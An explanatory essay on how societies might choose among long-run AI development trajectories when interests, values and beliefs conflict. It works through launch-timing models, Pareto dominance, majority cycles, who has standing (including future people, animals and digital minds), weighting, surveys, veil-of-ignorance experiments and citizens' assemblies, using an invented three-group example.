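# How to choose among long-run AI futures when people's interests conflict and no option is best for everyone

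## The options, the people affected and why none wins outright

Governments, companies and the public may soon make decisions about artificial intelligence whose effects last for centuries, and the people who will live with those effects want different things. Often no option is at least as good as every other for everyone, so the choice has to be made by some rule other than unanimity. Work on this problem comes from moral philosophy, AI governance and social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn many people's preferences into one decision.

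A trajectory is a long-run course of AI development together with the institutions that govern it. The same machines can lead to different trajectories depending on whether one firm, a few governments or a world body controls them. Much of the literature is about superintelligence, a general machine intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive ability. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, without trying to prove that this is likely, and ask what good policy would look like in that case.

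### What the choice covers

The most visible conflict is over the pace of development. Bostrom and colleagues see two separate reasons to care about progress: humanity should eventually reach its potential, and it should do so soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of the benefits. People differ in how much weight they give the second reason. Someone who hopes that advanced medicine will save their own life, or a parent's, needs it within a few decades at most. But safety work also takes time, and developers who race to be first have reason to cut safety research, refuse delays for testing, and avoid control methods that use up computing power or make a system perform worse.

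An AI transition could also change who holds control. It could concentrate income and influence in fewer hands, and it could reshuffle them, so that today's wealth and power predict tomorrow's less well. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways concentration might happen. If machines replace most labour, income shifts from wages to capital income, which has always been less equally distributed. The first builder of superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody can close. Automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the wider elite or the public. They claim only that extreme outcomes of this kind are more likely during such a transition than in ordinary times, not that any of them will happen.

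A laboratory's own decision about who controls its AI system also doesn't settle the question permanently. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that a powerful system gives outsiders a strong motive to seek a share in running it. Its creators may also fall out over what to use it for, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed its use.

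How widely the gains are shared is a separate question from who holds power, because a small group could hold all the power and still distribute the gains widely, while a government with broad participation could leave many people poor. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most actors should favour agreeing to some redistribution in advance. Nobody knows who will build advanced AI first, and extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot, so such an agreement would work like insurance and benefit nearly everyone who signs it. The argument weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify.

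Another consideration is lock-in, a state in which some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Definitions differ slightly. *What is lock-in*, an online survey of the term, includes one by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, which counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) prefers one by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Under this definition, there is notable uncertainty before the moment of lock-in about how some feature will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities keep more than a trivial probability afterwards.

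The two definitions can classify the same outcome differently. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, so nothing has frozen, but the outcome may still have shifted what the distant future is likely to contain. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and other lasting effects of early events, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. In practice, whatever one thinks about the technical feasibility of lock-in, an option can fix some features of society and leave others open, and people may object to what it fixes while welcoming the rest.

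### How the choice differs from ordinary policy

A parliament that sets a tax too high can lower it the following year, and voters can remove a government that refuses. Much of the case for majority rule in ordinary politics depends on this chance of correction, since the losers of one vote may win the next. If an AI future locks in its own institutions, the losing side loses permanently, and neither honest mistakes nor deliberate injustices can be corrected.

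The choice also puts people at risk who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If creating superintelligence risks human extinction, she shares that risk, and common ideas of fairness give her a claim to some of the benefits as compensation. If other people stopped the technology, she would also be exposed to the risks of a decision she had no say in. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts daily deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 and argues that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", with no safe baseline among them. A permanent ban would harm the old and the gravely ill most.

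Many of those affected do not yet exist. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the choice affects, even if they cannot speak for themselves, so future generations count. Digital minds, meaning possible AI systems whose welfare would matter morally, may count too. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the vast majority of all minds that ever exist will be digital. The number and kinds of such beings depend on which future is chosen, and their opinions may too. MacAskill expects that future designers will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of biological children. If so, later generations' approval would be weak evidence that their ancestors chose well, because the ancestors could have built that approval in.

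### Interests, values and beliefs

People may disagree about the best trajectory because they have different interests, meaning they stand to gain or lose different amounts. They may also hold different values, and so disagree about what would make a future good even for others, or have different beliefs about facts such as how dangerous the technology is. Bostrom's 2026 paper contains a small model of when to launch superintelligence that helps distinguish these sources of conflict, because each enters the model at a different point.

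The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everybody with probability x, it raises average life expectancy whenever

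(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97 percent. The figure marks the point at which expected years of life break even. It does not show that anyone ought to take such a gamble, and it leaves out every consideration other than length of life among people who already exist.

The highest risk worth running depends on how many years a person has left. If success adds only 20 years, the gamble is worthwhile for someone with 40 years left when (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 33 percent. For someone with 10 years left who would also gain 20, the condition is (1 − x) × 30 > 10, and the limit is about 67 percent. These two people can agree on every fact and every moral principle and still want different policies. Decision-makers and everyone else can differ in a similar way. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism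 Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

Whose years count depends on values. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts all the generations that might come later, so extinction is a far greater loss. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that, from this perspective, even very long delays can be worth it if they reduce the risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that counting life-years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children. A reply defending the paper granted that its perspective might be only one "caucus" in a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which rival moral views hold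 seats. People who care less about a benefit the later it comes should generally prefer a later launch, because the extra centuries of life count for less while the danger is immediate. But if life after the launch would be much better than life before it, impatience can lead them to prefer an earlier one.

In the fuller version of the model, where waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, the best launch date depends heavily on beliefs about the starting risk and the speed of that research. When the starting risk is low, the best date is usually as soon as possible. At higher risks it is later, typically by less than ten years. Fast research is a reason to launch early because the risk soon falls, and so is very slow research, because waiting then gains so little. The longest delays are best when research moves at a speed in between. If the risk is extreme and research makes almost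 no progress, it is best never to launch. Two people with the same interests and values can therefore disagree about whether to launch now or never, because they read the evidence on AI safety differently.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Häggström rejects Bostrom's conclusion and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. He mentions that he is 58 and that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. A man of that age has as much to gain from rejuvenation medicine as most people, so a difference of interests is unlikely to explain his disagreement with Bostrom, much of which probably comes from a different estimate of the danger.

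Conflicts with different sources need different remedies. New evidence can narrow a gap in beliefs, and a payment or a promised share can sometimes settle a clash of interests. Neither is sure to help when people disagree about what is worth having. In practice the sources are hard to separate. A company that expects to profit from moving quickly has a motive to believe that doing so is safe, and its staff may be unable to tell how much that motive shaped the belief.

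### An invented example

A small example, with invented options, groups and numbers, makes the structure of the problem visible. A society of three groups must choose one of four trajectories:

- Race: a few firms develop AI as fast as they can.
- Treaty: the leading powers agree on a slower pace.
- Joint project: one international programme builds the technology and shares the gains.
- Patchwork slowdown: countries apply their own brakes without coordinating.

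The Hurried want the benefits within their lifetimes and reason much as in Bostrom's model. The Cautious put avoiding catastrophe first. The Excluded live in countries without a frontier laboratory, meaning a developer of the most advanced AI systems. Each group scores each trajectory out of 100 by its own standards, and the score combines the group's interests, values and beliefs.

| | Hurried | Cautious | Excluded |
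|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Treaty | 60 | 70 | 35 |
| Joint project | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Patchwork slowdown | 50 | 45 | 30 |

There are possible reasons for these scores. The Excluded give Race a fair score because cheap products would reach them early, and mark Treaty down because it delays those products and leaves the leading powers in charge. The Hurried expect an international programme to be slow. No group likes Patchwork slowdown much, because national restrictions cause delays while developers in countries without them carry on. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same worry about jurisdictions that protect digital workers, which could lose out to competitors that do not.

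One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. In symbols, where u(i, A) is the score that group i gives option A, A dominates B when u(i, A) ≥ u(i, B) for every group i, with strict inequality for at least one. Treaty dominates Patchwork slowdown because every group scores it higher (60 against 50, 70 against 45 and 35 against 30). Bostrom and colleagues call an outcome inefficient when some other possible outcome is better in this way, and they count forfeited gains from cooperation among the typical causes. Patchwork slowdown forfeits such gains, but it might happen anyway because it is what remains if the leading powers fail to agree. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the scores, since Treaty would no longer dominate if the Excluded scored it at 29 instead of 35.

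Two options are Pareto-incomparable when each is better for someone, so that neither dominates. The four trajectories form six pairs, and every pair except Treaty and Patchwork slowdown is of this kind:

| Pair | Hurried prefer | Cautious prefer | Excluded prefer | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or Treaty | Race | Treaty | Race | Race, 2 to 1 |
| Treaty or Joint project | Treaty | Treaty | Joint project | Treaty, 2 to 1 |
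| Joint project or Race | Race | Joint project | Joint project | Joint project, 2 to 1 |
| Race or Patchwork slowdown | Race | Patchwork slowdown | Race | Race, 2 to 1 |
| Joint project or Patchwork slowdown | Patchwork slowdown | Joint project | Joint project | Joint project, 2 to 1 |
| Treaty or Patchwork slowdown | Treaty | Treaty | Treaty | Treaty, 3 to 0 |

Dominance rules out only the worst candidate here. Critch and Krueger similarly observe that people may never agree on which outcome from real AI systems is best, but that there may be many outcomes nearly everyone would consider worse than the present.

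Majority voting also fails to pick a winner, but in a different way. Suppose the groups are of equal size, so that any two outvote the third. Majorities then prefer Race to Treaty, Treaty to Joint project, and Joint project to Race. This is a majority cycle, in which every option that survives the dominance test loses to another. Each group's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the votes are added up.

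A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the society votes first between Race and Treaty and then puts the winner against Joint project, Joint project wins. If it starts with Treaty and Joint project, Race wins, and if it starts with Joint project and Race, Treaty wins. If the result is then locked in, the order of the two votes could affect people for centuries.

The cycle depends on the assumption of equal size. If the Excluded made up more than half of the population and every person had one vote, Joint project would beat every rival. If only citizens of countries with frontier laboratories could vote, and the Hurried outnumbered the Cautious among them, Race would. People not yet born have no column in the table at all. Who counts, and for how much, therefore has to come before any method of adding up preferences, and the other steps of the decision follow in this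 order:

1. Settle whose preferences count, and find out what they are.
2. Let people learn and deliberate, since they may come to want something else.
3. Rule out options that are worse for everyone or that no group should have to accept, and look for directions that the groups share.
4. Postpone the choices that nobody could undo, as far as they can wait.
5. Vote on the remaining options, or score them.
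6. Bargain over the result, and compensate those who lose by it.
7. Divide resources or spheres of control among groups whose values still conflict.
8. Test the whole procedure against standards of fairness and legitimacy.

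## Whose preferences count and how to learn them

Anyone who wants to base a decision on a society's preferences has to settle who counts, how to find out what they want, and how to combine the answers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum wrote about AI systems designed to follow society's ethical views, but people who choose a trajectory by vote or negotiation face the same decisions.

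Standing, or whose preferences count, has to be decided first because no procedure can determine who takes part in it. A vote can widen the electorate, but somebody must already have decided who can take part in that vote. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which began in the United States and other countries when men voted for it. An AI developer who tries to stay neutral by building a system that does "what people want" has the same problem, because the system's behaviour will depend on which people the developer chose to consult.

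### The candidates

The narrowest plausible group is the adult citizens of the states that lead in AI. Their governments can regulate the laboratories, and elections already let many of these citizens express their preferences. Baum quotes the economist Marglin, who in 1963 took as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On that view, foreigners and later generations matter to policy only as far as today's voters care about them.

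Even within those states, a rule limited to adults excludes the people who will live with the result longest. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum thinks excluding children may do little harm if their parents have a say, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But in Bostrom's model of launch timing, people with fewer years left have reason to accept more risk for the same gain. If voters cared mainly about their own lifespans, an electorate without children would lean towards an earlier launch.

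The case for including everyone alive starts from their exposure to risk. Bostrom and colleagues think this exposure gives even people who have never heard of AI a claim to some of the benefits. This is weaker than a claim to a vote, because a small group could compensate people without consulting them. Baum describes a stronger principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and counts it among the main reasons for consulting society. But there is no world electorate, and many governments that would represent their citizens in an international negotiation do not hold free elections.

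Future people are the largest group whose preferences might count. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) cites the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, who give 100 trillion as a very conservative estimate of the expected number of future people, or more than 10,000 for every person now alive. None of them can vote or answer a questionnaire, so someone else has to describe what they would want. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, and proposals to give future generations representatives in existing democracies rely on it.

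A proxy's guess about what future people want is hard to check because nobody from the future can correct it. In the invented example, one of the Hurried could argue that later generations will want to inherit a rich and advanced civilisation, which favours Race. One of the Cautious could answer that they will want, above all, to exist, which favours Treaty. If a proxy speaks for trillions of people, a small error or a little self-interest could decide the outcome.

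Whose preferences count may affect who comes to exist. Baum discusses posthumans, people whom technology has enhanced far beyond present human abilities. He cites a 2016 poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. A superintelligent system that followed only the wishes of living humans might therefore prevent posthumans from existing, but it might create them if it also counted the wishes of possible posthumans.

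Many animals can suffer, and a procedure that ignores them risks continuing or worsening the treatment of livestock in factory farms. Baum imagines robots taking over the work on these farms. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may repeat the existing cruelty, or increase it by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. If they also learn from the animals, they may find gentler methods or conclude that the animals should go free. Researchers can observe a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they don't know what it is like to be a cow, so they must make sweeping assumptions about what it wants. It is also unclear which animals to include. Baum reports inconclusive research on whether fish are sentient and some evidence that crayfish are.

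Digital minds raise a similar difficulty, because nobody knows how sophisticated an artificial system can become before it has experiences that matter morally. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a mind could run unseen inside a processor, with no face or voice to show distress, and that developers might create many of them by accident during training. Digital minds might also have different interests from humans. Treatment that would harm a person could be harmless to a mind that interprets it differently, and a designer might be able to build a highly intelligent system with no interest in avoiding servitude.

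Some writers want to avoid the problem by never building machines that would have a claim to standing. Baum cites the computer scientist Yampolskiy, who holds that machines should be "inferior by design" and have no rights. Baum objects that this could mean giving up some of the most capable and useful systems. He also suggests that an AI's values might be easier to measure because people could read them from its source code. This is harder with current systems, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters rather than rules a programmer wrote.

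### Voters who can copy themselves

Digital minds would also threaten the rule of one person, one vote. Suppose that an electorate has 1,000 members and that one of them, a digital mind, makes 1,000 copies of itself. If the copies think alike and each has a vote, they and the original cast 1,001 votes against 999 for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues argue that democracies would then have to accept one of three things:

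- They could deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds whose abilities and experiences match those of a human being.
- They could restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify for a vote.
- They could let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for copies. This would waste resources and push the poor out of politics.

Baum is torn over the same problem. Disenfranchising AI systems only because they would outnumber humans looks to him like apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. But granting them standing could give them control of every decision.

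Bostrom and colleagues suggest inherited votes as one alternative to equal voting. Present voters would start with one vote each, and their existing children would receive one on coming of age. Whenever a voter later created a new eligible being, whether a digital copy or a biological child, the two would divide the creator's vote. Each "clan" would keep the same total vote however fast it grew, so nobody would gain political influence by multiplying. In the example, the original and its 1,000 copies would still have one vote between them.

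One drawback of the proposal is that a person's share of the vote would depend on how many children their ancestors had, so an only grandchild could have several times the influence of each grandchild in a larger family. It would also preserve the initial distribution of votes for centuries. The proposal also leaves unclear what share a digital mind made by a company would get, since a company has no vote to divide.

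The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving more voting power to digital minds that run on faster computers. This would reduce the incentive to run many slow, cheap copies, but Bostrom and colleagues note that it would favour minds that can afford to run fast or whose jobs require speed. A society would need to adopt its preferred rule before copying becomes easy, because afterwards the copies could vote on the rule.

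People can also manipulate an electorate without digital technology. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of later work by its researcher Baum, warns that someone could try to influence an AI system that follows society's values by changing the society itself, through fertility policy or even genocide.

### How weights decide the result

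Once a society has settled who counts, it still has to decide for how much. Suppose that it chooses a trajectory by adding up the groups' scores, and that a point on one group's scale means as much as a point on another's, which is far from obvious. The totals under four sets of weights are:

| | All groups count once | Excluded count four times | Cautious count three times | Excluded do not count |
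|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 170 | 350 | 190 | 110 |
| Treaty | 165 | 270 | 305 | 130 |
| Joint project | 160 | 370 | 260 | 90 |
| Patchwork slowdown | 125 | 215 | 215 | 95 |

The groups' preferences are the same in every column, and only the weights change. With equal weights, Race wins narrowly. If the Excluded count four times because they have four times as many members, Joint project wins with 40 + 50 + (4 × 70) = 370. If the Cautious count three times because they act as proxies for future people, Treaty wins with 60 + (3 × 70) + 35 = 305. Treaty also wins if only the two groups in the leading states count.

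A small change in the weights can change which option wins. Treaty overtakes Race when the Cautious count for a tenth more than the others, though Joint project does so only when the Excluded count for more than twice as much. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can therefore often pick the winner, and has an incentive to describe that choice as technical.

A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives adding a firmer basis, but leaves the weights open. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, it assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so that a utility function U can represent them. It makes the same assumption about the decision-maker who acts for the group, and requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the decision-maker does too. The decision-maker's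 utility must then have the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where each w is a fixed weight. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. The theorem also takes the list of people from 1 to n as given, so it cannot help with standing.

### Many small claims against a few large ones

Counting the Cautious three times as proxies assumes that the claims of many future people add up. Longtermists, who put great moral weight on the distant future, make this assumption on a much larger scale. They argue that because so many people may live later, improving each one's prospects by a tiny amount can do far more expected good than helping people now. Curran accepts the arithmetic but denies that it settles what anyone ought to do.

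Her doubt begins with a case in which a bystander can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but doing so will make every passenger somewhat late. Most people think the bystander must stop the train, however many passengers there are. If small delays could add up to outweigh a death, the bystander ought to let the man die when there are enough passengers. One explanation for why this would be wrong is that no single person suffers the sum of all the delays.

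Curran then describes a philanthropist who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, all of whom will otherwise die. He could instead fund AI security research to protect a country of 100 million people, each of whom faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk. The expected number of lives saved is

100,000,000 × (0.000001 − 0.0000005) = 50,

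which is 40 more than the treatment would save. For each citizen, however, the research reduces the risk of death by only one in two million, while each patient goes from almost certain death to almost certain survival. If the philanthropist compares people one at a time, the patients have by far the stronger claims.

Some philosophers add up harms to different people only when each harm is serious enough to set against the harm on the other side. They would save ten people from quadriplegia before saving one person from death, but they don't think a headache is serious enough to set against a death. To find out whether a tiny risk of death is serious enough, Curran asks what people may refuse to do for one another. Suppose a man sees a child choking across a road, and crossing carries a very small risk that an unseen car will kill him. Most people think he has to cross. Curran concludes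 that so small a risk cannot justify leaving another person to die, and that 100 million such risks together cannot justify it either.

A defender of the research could reply that the philanthropist should consider the people who will actually die, not each citizen's chances. Curran agrees that this would help if the risks were independent, since about 50 more people could then be expected to die without the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone in the country or no one. Realistically, the research has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people and will otherwise save no one, so the philanthropist can't tell the ten patients that he expects anyone else to survive because of his decision.

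Curran considers several replies that longtermists could make. One is that many real dangers are much more likely than one in a million. She answers that the size of a claim depends on how much an action reduces the danger, and that people can rarely change the distant future with much certainty. Another reply is to treat a possible death as if it were certain when deciding which claims are serious enough to add together, and to discount it for its improbability only afterwards. Curran finds this rule implausibly strict, because it would forbid a new flight path that saved huge numbers of passengers some time if it created the slightest risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant.

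The more damaging objection is that Curran's conclusion discredits the moral theories she starts from. If they forbid spending on rare catastrophes whenever the same money could save a few identifiable people, they may also forbid ordinary preparation for natural disasters. Curran takes this objection seriously and ends by suggesting that perhaps no consistent theory can both require saving the man on the track and permit spending on catastrophic risks.

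Curran's argument is weaker when applied to a choice among trajectories than to a single donation. The philanthropist changes a probability by one in two million, but a group of powerful states choosing between Race and Treaty might change the danger by several percentage points, which would give each later person a much stronger claim. Curran also exempts actions whose effects on the distant future are highly probable, and a decision that locked in an institution for centuries could be one of them. Her reasoning is a good objection to a proxy who multiplies a tiny effect by trillions of people, but it gives little reason to ignore future people when a decision would clearly change their lives.

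### Asking the public

Surveys are usually the first step in measuring the preferences of people now alive. In the opinion article *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), a technology policy fellow at Georgetown University, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. Rose also mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. The article doesn't give the sample sizes or the questions asked, so these results support only the rough conclusion that many Americans want their government to act and doubt that it will do so well.

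They also give little information about superhuman AI or about which trajectory people want. Someone who thinks regulation is urgent could support Treaty, Joint project, the national restrictions of Patchwork slowdown, or even Race if the firms had to meet some safety standards. Rose notes that Americans agree much less about what the government should do first and who should be responsible for it.

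A more specific question would help, but its wording could influence the answer. One survey might ask whether companies should wait to build superhuman AI until experts consider it safe, and another might ask whether seriously ill people should wait longer for cures that such AI might discover. Both questions describe a consequence of Treaty, yet the same person might well approve of waiting in the first survey and reject it in the second. People who have thought often about a subject can notice when two questions conflict, but few have had reason to form a settled opinion about machines that do not exist.

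Measurements of people's preferences can differ widely even on a familiar subject such as time preference, which is how much people value benefits now over the same benefits later. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the annual rate at which people discounted the future ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity. An infinite rate gives the future no value, while a rate of minus 6 percent makes a benefit a century away count for almost 500 times as much as the same benefit today. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement. The choice of method could therefore matter more to a decision about the next several centuries than any difference between the groups.

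Watching what people do does not settle what they prefer either. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving suggests that she values speed, but she would say, if asked, that people should save fuel. Public attitudes to AI may contain a similar conflict, since Rose observes that Americans have grown more anxious about AI even as it has become part of their daily lives. A researcher might conclude from their use of AI products that they favour rapid development, but conclude the opposite from a questionnaire.

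### Incomplete preferences and the values behind them

So far, each group in the example could give every trajectory a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often cannot do this because they value things that have no common scale. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a small bonus for moving, such as a free plane ticket, would make them move. If they still prefer neither option with the bonus, their preferences are incomplete, and no single utility score can represent them.

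Researchers can represent incomplete preferences with ranges instead. Suppose that the Excluded cannot say how the early, cheap products of Race compare with the shared control of Joint project, and so score Race between 50 and 70 and Joint project between 60 and 80. If their scores count four times, Race receives between 310 and 390 points and Joint project between 330 and 410. Treaty, with 270, is behind both, but the ranges for Race and Joint project overlap, so the totals no longer determine which of the two should win. A survey that forced the Excluded to name exact numbers would hide this, and the society would treat an arbitrary answer as their considered view.

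The deeper objection is that a preference, such as for Treaty over Race, gives an ordering but not the reasons for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people often evaluate options by several standards, such as safety, freedom or fairness, then weigh those standards against one another where they can, and finally choose. A survey records only the choice. If a new option appears, or an old one turns out to work differently, the recorded preference gives little guidance, even though the person's values may be unchanged.

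Preferences can also adapt to bad conditions. People who have never had political influence may stop asking for it, an idea Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. The Excluded might score Race at 60 only because they have learned to expect nothing better than cheap products from rich countries. One response is to act on extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because some preferences change through drift or a deliberate choice to live differently rather than through better information.

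Adding up answers can also go wrong when the question does not match the purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. This is evidence about enjoyment, but it does not show that those people think the model should be allowed, since nobody asked them about the law or the writers. The researchers suggest that giving copyright holders a veto might be right in such a case. Where a system could cause harm, they would sometimes give more weight to the people it is most likely to affect, who may also understand the harm best.

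Their general advice is to treat stated preferences as information about what matters, and to align AI with standards that the people affected have negotiated. In practice, someone has to interpret those preferences. An official who can set aside a majority's answer because it misses the public's deeper values has more power than one who only counts votes, and may mistake their own values for the public's. Negotiated standards reduce that danger, but only people with standing can take part in the negotiation.

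### Choosing without knowing one's position

One way to limit self-interest is to ask people to choose as if they did not know which position they would occupy. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi used a similar idea to defend equal weights, reasoning that a person with an equal chance of being anyone, and no particular fear of risk, would choose the option with the best average. In the example, that option is Race if the three groups are the same size, though Race leaves the Cautious with only 10 points. If the Excluded have four times as many members as each of the other groups, it is Joint project. Rawls thought people behind the veil would pay special attention to whoever did worst.

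Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tested how people choose under such conditions in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, which reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant and three computer players gathered wood in separate fields in an online game (two of the researchers describe the design in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*). Some fields had many trees and others had few. The participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping the players. Under a maximising principle, it worked mainly in the dense fields, which increased the group's total harvest. Under a prioritising principle, it helped the players with sparse fields.

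Half of the participants chose behind the veil, before they knew which field they would have. They preferred the prioritising principle in all five versions of the game, whatever their political orientation or attitude to risk. Participants who already knew their field were more likely to choose the principle that benefited them. When asked for their reasons, people behind the veil talked more about fairness, while those who knew their field talked more about personal gain.

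The researchers then asked participants to imagine playing again in a different field. Those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their principle, even if it would now work against them. This matters for a lasting decision because people's positions will change while the arrangement may stay the same.

The experiments show that hiding people's positions can change what they choose in a simple case, but not that it would work for a choice of trajectory. The participants knew what each principle would do, while people choosing an AI future disagree about the consequences. A Cautious voter who forgot her own position would still believe that Race is dangerous, so the veil would only partly remove her disagreement with the Hurried. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports the researchers as saying that they studied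 a single harvesting scenario and that others should repeat the work across more regions and cultures.

The game's rules also fixed in advance whose interests counted, since participants knew they would occupy one of four fields. A person choosing an AI trajectory behind a veil of ignorance would need to know whether they might turn out to be a citizen of a poor country, someone born in 500 years, a farm animal or one of a thousand copies of a digital mind. Whoever designs the exercise has to decide that before it begins.

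## Deliberation before the decision

Some people who answer a survey about superhuman AI would change their minds if they heard the evidence and argued about it with people who want something else. A citizens' assembly gives that opportunity to a small group chosen by lot, who study a question, discuss it and then make a recommendation or decision. *AI governance*, a page by DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes such assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 of them by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion.

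### How an assembly works

Details vary, but most assemblies follow the same steps:

1. Selection by lot. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* gives a range of 40 to 800 members, few enough for the organisers to invest heavily in each one.
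2. Balanced briefing. Experts and campaigners from different sides explain the subject and answer questions.
3. Small groups. Members discuss what they have heard, usually with a facilitator who stops a few people from dominating.
4. Drafting. Members write recommendations, and other groups criticise them.
5. Vote. The whole assembly votes on each recommendation and publishes the results.
6. Answer. The government or other body that asked the question explains which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the rest.

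Selection by lot also changes the members' incentives. In Denizen's podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies*, DemocracyNext founder Claudia Chwalisz points out that members cannot seek re-election and need no campaign money, which removes much of the usual opportunity for lobbying. Lobbyists could still try to influence the members' briefing.

Governments differ most in what they do with an assembly's recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and the government held a referendum in 2018, in which 66 percent voted for the change. In France, the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention on Climate made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others.

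### What discussion can change

Some disagreement in the invented example may come from mistakes about the facts. The Excluded would probably give Race a lower score if witnesses persuaded them that firms would keep their best systems for customers in rich countries. Experts disagree about how dangerous superhuman AI is, so a briefing can't settle that question, but members can learn how wide the disagreement is and what it depends on.

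Members can also suggest new options. One of the Excluded might propose a version of Treaty that guarantees poorer countries early access to whatever passes the safety tests. A survey about the original four trajectories would not reveal this preference.

Discussion may even remove the majority cycle. Suppose that the Excluded lower Race from 60 points to below 35, which puts it behind Treaty, and that nobody else changes their mind. The rankings of the three options that survived the dominance test are then:

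| | Hurried | Cautious | Excluded, before | Excluded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Race | Treaty | Joint project | Joint project |
| Second | Treaty | Joint project | Race | Treaty |
| Third | Joint project | Race | Treaty | Race |

Treaty now beats Race because the Cautious and the Excluded both prefer it, and it still beats Joint project and Patchwork slowdown. The order of the votes no longer affects the result, although each of the three groups still has a different favourite.

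The cycle disappears because the options now fit on a line, ordered by how much control governments share, from Race through Treaty to Joint project. Each group has a favourite and likes an option less the further it lies from that favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Before the discussion, no line could work because each of the three options was some group's last choice, and when preferences are single-peaked, the middle option of three can't be anyone's last choice.

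*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in deliberative polls, where a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive a briefing, talk in small groups and answer the questions again. The study measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the invented example that share rises from two-thirds to 100 percent. In the real polls it also tended to rise, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally move closer to agreeing on the best option.

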